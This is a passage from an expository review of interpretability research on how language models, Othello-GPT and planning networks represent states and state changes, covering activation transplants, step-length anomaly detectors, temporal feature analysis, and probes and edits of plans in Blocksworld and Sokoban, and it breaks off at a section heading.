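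The controls strongly suggest that the model carries a total forward, at least in gpt-oss-20b. Writing the row's own activations back changed nothing. Donors with the same total but different padding left all 8 answers unchanged, so the window was not simply marking a place in the text. When the window came from earlier in the donor row, the model answered with the total up to that point plus the new items.

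The total was also spread across several items. In gpt-oss-20b, inserting a window of one, two or four items had no effect, and even the eight-item window had no effect when the researchers inserted it only from layer 9 upward.

Probes could read the total in places where the model made little use of it. Linear probes at the final word recovered the count in every layer tested, in all six open models, but moving the activations there along the probe's direction almost never changed the answer. Shifting the count at all the item positions in the middle layers changed the answer in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each one-item shift. At lengths where the models could no longer count, the count probes read from the early layers still rose with the true count, while the count they read from the last layer fell.

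The transplant shows that later positions use the total computed at an earlier position and don't count again from the start. But none of this shows that the model adds one at every item. It could compute the total at each position from everything before it, much as a transformer can count presses of a switch in one attention step.

### The same transplant on a history of swaps

Dai and Fan next used the transplant on gemma-4-26b with a task that involves no counting. Three to five objects start at lettered locations, a few sentences such as "Swap the objects in B and C" follow, and the model must immediately output an object's location.

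In their first attempt, they took a donor text with a different last swap and transplanted the activations of the sentence describing that swap into the original text. All 144 answers about the affected objects changed to the donor's locations. But when they asked what the last swap had been, the model gave the donor's swap in all 48 cases. The transplant had replaced the event, which alone could explain the new locations, so they discarded the design.

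In the second design, the donor text differs from the original in the first swap. For example, let red start at A, blue at B and green at C. The original text swaps A and B, then B and C, which leaves red at C. The donor swaps A and C, then B and C, which leaves red at B. The researchers transplant only the activations for "Swap the objects in B and C", from layer 8 upward, and ask the model where red is. Because that sentence is the same in both texts, an answer of B can't come from a change in the last instruction.

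The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the donor's locations. In the sham edit, the researchers wrote the text's own activations back. In the last column, they replaced everything the network had stored for the whole history.

| Objects | Donor's first swap | Transplant | Sham | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a different pair | 56% | 16% | 71% |
| 3 | no effect | 59% | 33% | 78% |
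| 4 | a different pair | 29% | 13% | 65% |
| 4 | no effect | 47% | 39% | 92% |
| 5 | a different pair | 28% | 13% | 76% |
| 5 | no effect | 44% | 32% | 91% |

In every row, the model still reported the first swap in its own text correctly in all 48 cases. Objects with the same location in both texts nearly always kept that location in the model's answers. The edit therefore changed the reported locations without changing the model's access to the events.

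The effect ranges from 40 percentage points above the sham edit in the top row to 8 in the fourth. Over all 738 questions, the rates are 42 percent for the transplant, 22 percent for the sham and 77 percent for the whole history, so the last sentence carries only part of what determines the answer. The sham edit puts back what was already there, so its rates presumably reflect the model's ordinary mistakes. In the rows where the donor's first swap had no effect, the model answered about a third of the time after the sham edit as though its own first swap had never happened.

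Dai and Fan conclude that the activations at the last sentence hold the state. Their design can't quite establish this, because both texts start from the same arrangement. The activations might instead hold the combined effect of the two swaps, like the products in the associative algorithm, or a copy of the first swap passed forward to the later words. Either would change the answer in the same way.

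A donor text with the same swaps but a different starting arrangement could test whether the activations encode the objects' locations. If the donor begins with red at B and blue at A, the two swaps leave red at A, whereas the original text leaves it at C. If transplanting the donor's activations changes the answer from C to A, the activations encode locations. If the answer stays at C, they probably encode a combined map of the swaps or the events themselves.

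### Where tracking breaks, and what reasoning restores

Without a transplant, gemma-4-26b tracked one swap perfectly. Its accuracy on an object that the last swap had moved fell to 88 to 94 percent after two swaps, 60 to 75 percent after three and 40 to 71 percent after four, depending on the number of objects. It always reported the last swap correctly, and it usually answered correctly when the prompt gave the current arrangement, so the difficulty is in working out the arrangement from the swaps.

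Some of the model's errors are odd if it only looks things up. With four objects and three swaps, it correctly located an object that had not been swapped just 31 percent of the time, although it could have done so by copying the object's starting location.

Some models can track objects through far more than three swaps. Dai and Fan also tested models through commercial services, with four objects and reasoning switched off. GPT-5.2 kept track for about 4 swaps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 46 and Claude Opus 4.5 for 131. About half of the swaps involve any given object, so 131 swaps would leave a chain of around 65 moves to follow for a model that worked out the answer only after reading the question. It seems unlikely that a model does this, but nobody has looked inside these models to check. The commercially served version of gemma-4-26b did not track reliably at any number of swaps, and Dai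 and Fan could not explain why it did worse than the copy they ran themselves.

A model can recover from the transplant if it reasons in writing before it answers. Dai and Fan took histories in which the transplant had made the model give the donor's location for an object, and repeated the transplant with reasoning switched on. The model gave the correct location in 38 of 39 complete replies. It wrote out the starting arrangement and applied the swaps in order, which it could do because the original text was still in its input. The only visible trace of the transplant was longer reasoning, at 203 tokens instead of 135 with three objects and 210 instead of 165 with four.

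*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) found a related effect in a small file-management task for AI agents. Messages announce that a file's lock has been toggled but don't say whether the file is now locked, so the agent has to combine each event with the file's previous state. Without reasoning, 22.8 percent of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked file, compared with about 2 percent with reasoning.

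Keeping earlier notes in the prompt did not ensure that the model acted on the current state. In 75 cases, the latest note correctly recorded that a file was unlocked, and a toggle then locked it. Without reasoning, the model still moved the file in 31 of these cases, but in only 10 when the researchers deleted the notes. Reasoning made its actions follow the toggles much more closely, though it still moved the locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. People who oversee agents therefore can't assume that a model that has the latest event right also has the state right.

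### Why the studies disagree

The evidence from box texts suggests that models keep marks on events and work out one box when the question comes. The swap histories suggest that recent words already carry a result. The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Box texts | Single swap | Swap histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | CodeLlama-13B, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-2B | Gemma 9B and 12B, Llama 3B and 8B | gemma-4-26b |
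| What the instructions name | objects and boxes | boxes | locations |
| Order of instructions | seldom matters | one swap only | always matters |
| Where researchers looked for a stored state | one token at a time | one token at a time | a whole sentence, 12 or 13 tokens |

The difference in task is probably the most important one. In the box texts, the last sentence that names the key gives its location, so a model can search all the sentences in parallel. Tang and colleagues suggest that these explicit mentions make models less likely to track the state. A swap of B and C doesn't name the objects it moves, and a model has to combine two successive swaps at some point. The single swap is an intermediate case, because it names no objects but requires only one redirection.

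The disagreement could also come from the methods alone. A linear probe at one token can miss a state that is spread over a sentence, and so can a patch at a single full stop. The counting experiments, in which short windows carried nothing, show that this can happen. In those experiments, later positions also picked up the total in the lower layers, which the last-layer probes at the box numbers did not examine. However, the transplant changed well under half of the answers, so the model may well look things up in the earlier text too.

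It is harder to tell whether the choice of models explains the conflict. Gemma models appear on both sides, so the model family alone doesn't explain it. But the swap-history result comes only from gemma-4-26b, which is newer and larger than the others.

Running the same transplant in one model on two wordings of the box task would help to decide. In both, the key starts in Box 1 and the cup in Box 2. One wording names the objects: "Move the key from Box 1 to Box 3", then "Move the cup from Box 2 to Box 5". The other says "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 3", then "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 5". In the donor text the first instruction sends the key to Box 4, and the last sentence is the same as before. The researcher transplants that last sentence and asks where the key is. (Real tests should use longer histories, in which the contents move several times.)

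If the answer shifts to Box 4 only when the instructions leave the objects unnamed, the task explains the conflict, and models carry a result forward only when they can't look it up later. If the answer shifts with both wordings, the probes on the box texts missed information that was present. If it shifts with neither, the earlier result depends on swaps or on gemma-4-26b, and the next step would be to repeat the swap histories in Llama-3.1-70B.

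## Measuring how much the activations change at each step

The language-model studies used probes and transplants, each to test for something specific, such as a total or an object's location. It takes less work to measure how far the activations move from one token to the next, a distance called the *step length*. This requires no labels and no prior decision about what the movement means, so in principle it could reveal changes that nobody had thought to probe for. However, activations move at every token, whether or not anything has changed in the world that the text or the game describes.

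### 5 and 5.10

Suppose that reading a new word always moves the activations a distance of 5, and that a word reporting a change in the world also moves them a distance of 1 at right angles to the first movement. The step length is then √(5² + 1²) ≈ 5.10 with the change and 5 without it.

A probe along the second direction outputs 1 or 0 and is always correct. Step length differs by only 2 percent between the two cases, which would be enough to tell them apart if every word moved the activations by exactly 5. If that distance instead varies from word to word with a standard deviation of 0.5, step length has an AUROC of only about 0.56. Step length keeps only the size of the movement, while the *activation delta*, which is the new vector minus the old one, also keeps its direction, so some monitors for agents use the delta.

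Step length can also increase at the wrong time. Suppose one direction holds 1 if the latest instruction changed something and 0 if it didn't. In the three-box example, this value stays at 1 from step 1 to step 3, so it adds nothing to the step length while the objects are moving. It drops to 0 at step 4, which adds to the step length even though no object moves.

Something similar happens with Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" labels. The point of view passes to the other player after every move, so an unflipped disc switches label, while a flipped disc keeps its label because its colour changes too. Cao and colleagues examined 1,000 moves that each flipped exactly one disc, with an average of about 25 other discs on the board. On average, the labels therefore changed on about 25 squares where nothing had happened and stayed the same on the square where a disc had flipped.

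A probe that reads the disc's square can easily detect the flip. Cao and colleagues compared each of these moves with another legal move from the same position that did not flip the disc. Their board probe's odds of "mine" versus "theirs" for that square typically differed between the two moves by a factor of about a million.

### Three ways to break the rules

Cao and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the network's activations reveal an illegal move. They divided illegal moves into moves to an occupied square, moves to an empty square that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. In 800 games, they replaced single moves with illegal ones, so the legal and illegal versions had the same history up to that point. They then trained linear probes on the activations after the sixth of the eight layers.

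A probe that distinguished legal from illegal moves reached an AUROC of 0.94. A second probe, which also had to identify the type of violation, was 78 percent accurate, compared with 25 percent by chance. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, with an F1 of 0.64, which is odd because those moves are the easiest to spot in the input. Nobody plays on the four centre squares, so a move to an occupied square always repeats an earlier move. The network learned to predict moves and never had to judge whether a given move was legal, which may be why it doesn't mark repeats more clearly.

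The second method uses no examples of illegal moves. With z_t as the activation vector at move t, it computes

d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖

g_t = −(d_t − μ_t) / σ_t

S_t = √(m/2) × (mean of g_t to g_{t+m−1} − mean of g_{t−m} to g_{t−1}), with m = 4

Here μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the step length at the same move number in legal games. Because of the minus sign, g is positive when a step is shorter than average. S is therefore high when the four steps starting with the step into move t are shorter, relative to legal games, than the four steps before them. The factor √(m/2) would give S a standard deviation of 1 if the steps were independent. For example, if the earlier steps are average and the later ones are each half a standard deviation shorter than average, S is √2 × 0.5 = 0.71.

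The detector had an AUROC of about 0.68 for illegal moves overall when scored against legal replacements at the same point in the same game. The AUROC was 0.76 for moves that trap nothing and 0.60 for moves to occupied squares. When Cao and colleagues scored one legal replacement against another, the AUROC was close to 0.5, as expected. They also measured step length between the feature vectors of eight kinds of sparse autoencoder. The best kind raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75, still well below the trained probe's 0.94.

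An AUROC of 0.68 is too low for a practical alarm. At the threshold Cao and colleagues chose, the detector caught 66 percent of illegal moves and passed 68 percent of legal ones. In a game with 50 scored moves, one of them illegal, it would raise about 16 false alarms. Each move's score also depends on the three moves after it, so the detector can't flag a move as it happens.

Another complication is that the rest of the original game followed each replacement unchanged, although it no longer fitted the board. Legal replacements had the same problem, so it can't explain the whole difference, but an illegal move may well make more of the later moves impossible. The network also didn't choose these illegal moves, and its own mistakes might look different.

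Two other label-free measures did worse. The length of the activation vector rose or fell after a violation depending on whether Cao and colleagues used the raw activations or one of the autoencoders. The angle between successive steps never had an AUROC above 0.57. In language models, that angle may be more useful as a sign of uncertainty. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) links sharper bends in the activations' path to less certain predictions of the next word.

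It isn't clear why steps become shorter after an illegal move. The colour labels suggest that at least the first step should be longer, because when a move traps nothing, every disc already on the board switches label. The detector is therefore probably not measuring how much of the board the network updates. Cao and colleagues present the link as a correlation and leave causal tests to future work. They also note that the scores of legal and illegal moves overlap heavily and that the detector can't identify which rule a move broke.

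### What the context already accounts for

Step length compares each activation vector with the one just before it. One could instead compare it with all the earlier vectors in the same text to measure how much is new. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) first measured how well a weighted sum of the earlier vectors can reproduce an activation vector. With 500 earlier tokens, the sum reproduced up to 80 percent of the variance.

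That figure is the share of the current vector that can be reconstructed from past vectors. It may be much larger than the share that could be predicted, because the calculation uses the current vector to choose the best weights. Some of the share also arises by chance. One of the models, Gemma-2-2B, has 2,304 numbers in its residual stream, so 500 vectors pointing in unrelated directions would capture about 22 percent of a random vector.

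Their method, *Temporal Feature Analysis*, divides each activation vector into two parts:

activation ≈ predictable part + novel part

An attention layer compares the current vector with the earlier ones and blends the earlier ones to form the predictable part. A sparse autoencoder then represents the remainder using a small number of features. Lubana and colleagues trained the two together on the activations from a billion tokens. As before, the current vector helps to choose the blend, so the "predictable" part is not predicted from the earlier vectors alone.

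The predictable part makes up 74 to 81 percent of the reconstruction by vector length. But on its own it explains only 11 to 17 percent of the variance, while the novel part explains 64 to 66 percent. The predictable part seems to supply a large and fairly steady background, while the novel part seems to supply most of the differences between tokens.

Lubana and colleagues confirmed this by separating the slow and fast fluctuations in a story's activations. The predictable part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slow fluctuations and 0.18 to the fast ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The novel part had a similarity of 0.19 to the slow fluctuations and 0.75 to the fast ones. Ordinary sparse autoencoders were closer to the fast fluctuations (0.54) than to the slow ones (0.35 to 0.37).

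The split also depends on the model and layer. The two parts compete during training, and in Llama models the novel part sometimes dominated until Lubana and colleagues switched to a different kind of autoencoder. The method worked best in middle layers. In a deeper layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the predictable part no longer dominated.

### Episodes and garden paths

Lubana and colleagues tested the method on 50 short stories with sudden turns. GPT-5 wrote the stories and marked where each new event began. These events are whole episodes lasting many words, unlike a single instruction to move a key. The predictable parts of two tokens were much more alike when the tokens came from the same episode than from different ones. The similarity was generally low for the novel part and for ordinary sparse autoencoders.

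We would expect this if the predictable part represents the current episode. However, tokens from the same episode are also closer together in the text. If a story has four episodes of 30 tokens each, two tokens from the same episode are about 10 tokens apart on average, and two from different episodes about 50. Anything that drifts slowly through a story would make the closer pairs more similar, even if it were unrelated to the plot. To rule this out, the test needs to compare pairs within an episode to pairs that cross a boundary at the same distance, or compare the real boundaries to arbitrary ones. The similarity maps do show distinct blocks that seem to line up with the episodes, which is some evidence against a uniform drift.

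The other language test used *garden-path sentences*, which lead readers into a wrong interpretation. In "The old man the boat", most people first take "man" as a noun, but it is the verb. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with clearer versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". They averaged the codes for the subject, verb and object, and measured how similar these averages were. For the predictable part, the similarities were almost the same in both kinds of sentence, but they varied a great deal for the novel part and the ordinary autoencoders. When Lubana and colleagues used the predictable part to group words by similarity, "man" was also joined to its object, as the correct reading requires.

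Lubana and colleagues conclude that the predictable part captures the structure needed to understand the sentence. Because the model reads from left to right, its activations at "man" can't yet reflect "the boat", and they suggest that the activations hold all the possible readings at once. But the similarities would also stay the same if the predictable part did not encode the difference between the readings. One could check this by training a probe to tell whether an ambiguous word is a noun or a verb, and testing it on the predictable part after later words have resolved the ambiguity.

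Lubana and colleagues also ran a small causal test. The model read a list of words produced by wandering around a 3 × 3 grid with a word on each square, and learned from the list which words were neighbours. They then replaced the last word's representation with that of another square. When they did this with the predictable part, the next-word predictions shifted to the new square's neighbours for four of the nine squares. Editing the novel part also worked for two of those four. Position in the grid is a state in the sense of the box examples, so this test is the most direct evidence that the predictable part can contain a state, although the edit failed for five of the nine squares.

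### Expected changes and surprising words

The predictable part often matches the state and the novel part the change, because most things in a story stay the same from one word to the next. However, some changes are predictable, and a word can also give new information about a state that hasn't changed.

A change can be entirely expected. In a countdown from ten, the number changes with every word, and a reader knows each new number in advance. In Othello, whose turn it is changes just as predictably when neither player has to pass. If the earlier activations account for these changes, a search through the novel part of the activations will miss them.

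A surprising word may also leave the described situation unchanged. "The aubergine-coloured key is still in Box 1" contains an unusual adjective, but the key hasn't moved. Similarly, a reader who has to reinterpret "man" in a garden-path sentence revises the sentence's grammar but not the location of anything it describes.

Work on other autoencoders gives further reasons for caution. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lets each feature carry over from token to token at its own rate. The fast features often respond to letters, parts of words or grammatical patterns, while the slow ones more often reflect broad subjects. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) encourages one group of features to stay similar between neighbouring tokens, and likewise finds meaning and context in that group and syntax in the other. So a feature that comes and goes quickly may only be responding to spelling.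 An object's location could last for one sentence or a whole chapter, so it doesn't clearly belong with either the fast or the slow features.

Sentence boundaries are a particular problem when measuring step length. In *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, He, Homan and Hinzen (2026) ran a language model on the stories from a reading experiment. The path of its activations was straighter at the ends of sentences, and larger updates followed. In the box texts, every instruction is a sentence, so a long step after an instruction could be due to the full stop rather than the key. A fair comparison would use sentences of the same form and length, only some of which describe something being moved.

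Movement of the activations also reflects more than how surprising each word is. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) found that departures from the recent path of the activations predict how much effort a word takes for human readers, beyond what the word's improbability predicts. Large movements can therefore reflect something that a list of unlikely words would miss, though it may be a break in the theme or the grammar rather than a change in the situation described.

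### Do bigger steps mean better reasoning?

Reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering, provide thousands of steps to measure. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, looked at changes in two directions. The first is the usual step length between successive tokens, measured at each layer. The second is how far each layer moves the activation vector at a single token. With w as the weight of layer l at token t, their score is

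w(t, l) = exp(change made by layer l) / sum of the same quantity over all layers

score = average over tokens of Σ_l w(t, l) × (step length at layer l)

The layers that change a token's vector most therefore get the most weight. In practice, a single layer nearly always gets almost all of it. If one layer moves the vector by 10 units more than another, its weight is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as large. When Furuya and Tanimura used only the layer that moved the vector most at each token, the AUROC changed by no more than 0.0003.

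They tested whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones. These are the AUROCs on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. The last column gives the results for a much simpler rule, which treats shorter responses as more likely to be right.

| Model | Layer-weighted steps | Plain average step | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
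| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (not a reasoning model) | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.79 |

In the reasoning models, larger steps are associated with correct answers, but counting the tokens predicts correctness about as well and requires no access to the activations. On science and engineering questions, the weighted score was slightly better than the count for the three Qwen3 models, at 0.77 to 0.80 compared with 0.73 to 0.78. It was worse than the count for the other two reasoning models. For gpt-oss-20b, the weighted score was 0.53, barely above chance, compared with 0.73 for the count.

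Response length is also the most obvious confound, because the score might indirectly measure it. Furuya and Tanimura grouped Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 responses by length, and the score still predicted correctness within the groups. This is the right check, but they report it for only one model and one set of problems.

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) show in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* that differences in response length can reverse a comparison between activation paths. They measured how direct each path was by dividing the distance between its ends by the total length of its steps. This ratio tends to be lower for longer paths. In a random walk with equal steps, it is about 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000, because the distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Harder problems led to longer responses, and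 their paths looked less direct. After the researchers corrected for length, harder problems had more direct paths in programming, mathematics and logic puzzles.

Reasoning models and ordinary ones differed clearly only in programming, where the median correlation between difficulty and corrected directness was 0.41 for reasoning models and −0.04 for the others. In logic puzzles, the medians were almost the same, at 0.26 and 0.24. Furuya and Tanimura's score is less affected by response length, because an average step length doesn't automatically shrink as a response gets longer. Length may still affect the score if longer responses contain more of certain kinds of token, such as repeated checks, with steps of a different size.

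In one of Furuya and Tanimura's tests, the direction of the steps seems to matter at least as much as their size, although they suggest that size carries the signal and direction mostly doesn't. They replaced distance with cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the vectors, and the AUROC for the Qwen3 models on a set of school mathematics problems was between 0.16 and 0.19. This is far enough below 0.5 that lower similarity between successive vectors predicts a right answer with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84, compared with 0.79 to 0.82 for the plain step length.

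The score becomes informative before the response is complete. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the first quarter of the tokens gave 0.69 and the first half gave 0.73, compared with 0.74 for the whole response. A live monitor would have to use a fixed number of tokens instead of a fraction, because the length of the response isn't known until the model has finished.

To find out what the score measures, Furuya and Tanimura varied how much reasoning Qwen3-4B had to do on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The score was higher for the version trained to reason than for the base model, and higher still when they switched its reasoning on. When they put more of a worked solution in the prompt, the score fell for both right and wrong answers. These results fit the idea that larger steps reflect computation the model does itself.

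A set of graduate-level science questions was an exception. On these, switching reasoning on raised accuracy but lowered the score to about the level of the base model. Furuya and Tanimura suggest that the longer responses mixed reasoning with recall of facts, which lowered the average. That is plausible, but it means a lower score can accompany either more or less reasoning.

The score and accuracy also moved in opposite directions when they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on solutions to the mathematics problems and tested it on the same problems. Accuracy rose slightly while the score fell steadily. A threshold set before the fine-tuning would therefore have marked more of the model's answers as doubtful, even though slightly more of them were correct.

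## What a planning network encodes about the action it is about to take

The probes and step lengths described so far measure changes that have already appeared in the input. A network that chooses actions might also encode changes that have not happened yet. It could encode its *next action* (the move or command it is about to output), the *change* that this action would make, or the *goal* (the state that the whole series of actions should bring about).

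### Three blocks and one arm

In Blocksworld, a standard problem for planning programs, an arm moves blocks around on a table. It can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. The arm holds one block at a time and can't lift a block that has another on top.

| Starting state | Goal | Next action | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on B, C on the table | B on C | Unstack A from B | A: B → arm |
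| A on B, C on the table | C on B | Unstack A from B | A: B → arm |
| A, B and C on the table | B on C | Pick up B | B: table → arm |
| A on B, C in the arm | B on C | Unstack A from B | none |

Unstacking A is the right first step whether the goal is B on C or C on B, so neither the action nor the change reveals the goal. The goal doesn't determine the action either. If the goal is B on C but all three blocks are on the table, the arm should start by picking up B. In the last row, the planner mistakenly chooses an invalid action, which changes nothing because the arm is already holding a block.

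Whether an action is valid depends on the state as well as the action. "Unstack A from B" is valid only if the arm is empty. When A is on B and the arm is empty, "Pick up C" is valid but "Pick up B" is not. A network therefore has to combine information about the state and the action to tell whether the action is valid. In Blocksworld, this amounts to working out whether the action would change the state.

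### Valid actions and missing facts

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, looked for this information in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They fine-tuned separate copies on three kinds of written plan: optimal plans from a conventional planning program, random sequences of valid actions, and random sequences of valid actions that never returned to an earlier state. One set of problems had three to five blocks, and another involved flying packages between cities. All the copies reached the goal in at least 97 percent of new problems of the same size.

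For the probes, they stopped a model's plan at a random step and appended each possible next action in turn, valid or not. They then averaged the activations over the words of that action. The probes therefore concern an action already in the text, not one the model is about to generate.

| Training plans | Validity probe (F1) | Valid actions ranked first, blocks | Valid actions ranked first, packages |
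|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 1.0 | 80% | 82% |
| Random, no repeated states | about 1.0 | 36% | 33% |
| Optimal | about 1.0 | 9% | 4% |

The probes reached these scores by the middle layers. Information about the arm alone can't explain them. Three blocks allow 18 actions, and only two are valid when A is on B, C is on the table and the arm is empty. A probe that detected only the empty arm would accept all nine lifting actions, with a precision of 2/9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.36. To score close to 1.0, a probe also needs information about where the blocks are.

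The last two columns show how often a model gave every valid action a higher probability than every invalid one. The models trained on optimal plans almost never did, although nearly all the plans they generated were valid. This can happen because training on optimal plans rewards a model for finding the best action, regardless of how it ranks the others. The activations can separate valid from invalid actions even when the output probabilities do not.

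Emami and colleagues also trained a probe for each fact about the state after the action. The probe for "the arm is empty" was perfect, while the probes for which block is on which did poorly. In the package problems, the probes for each package's location scored worst.

The perfect score is weak evidence that the model tracks the state. The arm is always full after a valid "pick up" or "unstack" and empty after a valid "put down" or "stack", so the arm's state can be inferred from the verb alone, and the probe reads activations at that verb. Finding out what block D is standing on after an action that moves A requires a record of the earlier state. The probes read facts of this kind poorly, although Emami and colleagues point out that a high F1 is also harder to reach for rare facts.

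The two results seem to conflict, since a model can't judge "Unstack A from B" without some information about whether A is on B. The model may retrieve only the facts that the action depends on. That would resemble the box texts, where Tang and colleagues could read the contents of the box in question but not of all the boxes. A researcher could test this by scoring each "on" probe separately for actions that name both of the probe's blocks and actions that name neither.

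Emami and colleagues did not edit the activations, so it is unclear whether the models use the validity information. With six to ten blocks, the validity probes still did well, but planning got much worse. At ten blocks, 4 percent of plans were valid for the model trained on random plans without repeated states, and 10 percent for the one trained on optimal plans. The study probed only valid plans, so the probe results may not cover the activations from plans that went wrong, and they don't show that the models ignored the information.

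### Where a Sokoban agent will push its boxes

In Blocksworld, a valid action always makes the same change. In Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares, "move right" can shift the player one square, shift the player and a box, or do nothing if a wall is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push may make the puzzle impossible to solve.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in simulator. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the network updates them three times before each move.

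Their probes predicted two things about each square. One was the direction in which the agent would next step *onto* the square, and the other was the direction in which it would next push a box *off* it. Either answer could also be "never". These are the F1 scores for the four directions in the second layer, with baseline probes that read the board instead of the activations:

| Probe target | Area the probe reads | Activations | Board |
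|---|---|---|---|
| Agent steps onto the square | the square itself | 0.82–0.83 | 0–0.23 |
| Agent steps onto the square | 3 × 3 squares | 0.86–0.87 | 0.33–0.35 |
| Box leaves the square | the square itself | 0.91–0.93 | 0–0.31 |
| Box leaves the square | 3 × 3 squares | 0.93–0.94 | 0.40–0.42 |

The board determines what this network will do, so a baseline that solved the puzzle the same way would predict its actions perfectly. Comparing the probe with the baseline shows that the network has already computed most of what is needed for this prediction and stored the result at the square it concerns. Adding the neighbouring squares as input improves the baseline much more than the probe.

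Probes for the direction in which the agent would *leave* a square did moderately worse than those for the direction of arrival, at least when they read a single square. Probes for the agent's action a fixed number of steps ahead, from one to ten, did only slightly better than their baseline, even though they read the whole board. The network therefore seems to organise its plan by place rather than as a sequence of moves such as "left, left, up, right".

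Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, probed a similar network on harder puzzles. The probe for the agent predicted the direction in which it would leave each square, with an F1 of 72 percent. The probe for the boxes had an F1 of 86 percent and was still more than 90 percent accurate about pushes up to 50 steps away.

### Changing the plan

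Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations at squares along the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move where the long route begins. They counted an edit as successful if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
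|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random directions | 32% | 31% | 4% |

In Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 experiments, editing the box direction worked better than editing the agent's direction. They tried to change individual moves in ordinary hard puzzles, editing only the square in question. Editing the box direction had the intended effect 49 percent of the time, or 82.5 percent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. For the agent's direction, the figures were 7 and 21 percent.

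The puzzles probably explain much of the difference. Bush and colleagues used puzzles with a ready-made alternative to the short route, and they also blocked the short route at every step. When they left out the blocking, success fell much more for the agent's route than for the box's. In ordinary puzzles, the agent mostly has to go where the next push requires, so an edit to its own path competes with the plan for the boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that once they stopped editing, the network usually made a better plan and followed it.

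In a later study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found without probes that single channels represent what the earlier probes were used to find. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer stores for each square. In a "box right" channel, a high value at a square means that a box on that square will go right. Editing the box channels changed the agent's action as intended in 86 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent for the agent channels. The agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test did not exclude pushes. Other channels hold just the next action, and editing those worked at least 98.9 percent of the time.

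The network therefore represents its next action separately from upcoming pushes. The representation of the next action is short-lived and almost completely determines the output, while the pushes it represents extend far into the future and can still change.

### Future changes, or a stored plan?

The Sokoban network encodes future changes, as defined at the start, because "a box will go right from this square" specifies both the box's old position and its new one. But the network also keeps these representations from one move to the next, as it would any other stored information.

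In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tested this storage directly by erasing what certain channels had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute their values from the current board. Erasing the 59 channels that represent paths lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 percent. This suggests that the network relies on a stored plan, since erasing the old plan should do little harm if the network makes a new one before every move.

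Bush and colleagues saw signs of the same thing when they altered puzzles during play. When they added a wall across the planned route, the plan shifted to another route over the next few steps. The network sometimes kept a longer route after they removed a wall to open a shorter one, though it would have been more likely to find the shortcut if it had planned afresh.

The plan also contains pushes that never happen. In one puzzle with two equally good routes, the channels for both were active at first. The slightly stronger set then suppressed the other through connections between channels for different directions. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut those connections, both routes stayed active. An active channel is therefore a candidate for a future change, and the network may hold two incompatible candidates at once.

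Each entry is also conditional. It specifies what should happen to a box if one is on that square, but does not specify when. This matters when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The network keeps the second push in a separate "long-term" channel and moves it to the short-term channel after the first box has gone through.

The weights encode the rule for what a push does. The connections within a "right" channel spread activity one square to the right from a box and one square to the left from a target, so that the two halves of a route can meet. Walls produce negative values that stop the spread and can erase a route that leads nowhere. These weights contain part of a transition map, since they encode how each move changes the box's position, wherever the box is. The activations hold the particular pushes that the network has assembled using these weights.

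Forming the plan takes time, as one would expect if the network builds it a few squares at a time. Bush and colleagues designed puzzles in which an obvious first push blocks a corridor with another box at its far end. The network solved at least half of these puzzles straight away when the corridor had length 2, but had to stand still for three steps first to solve that many when it had length 14.

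### The next event in a story

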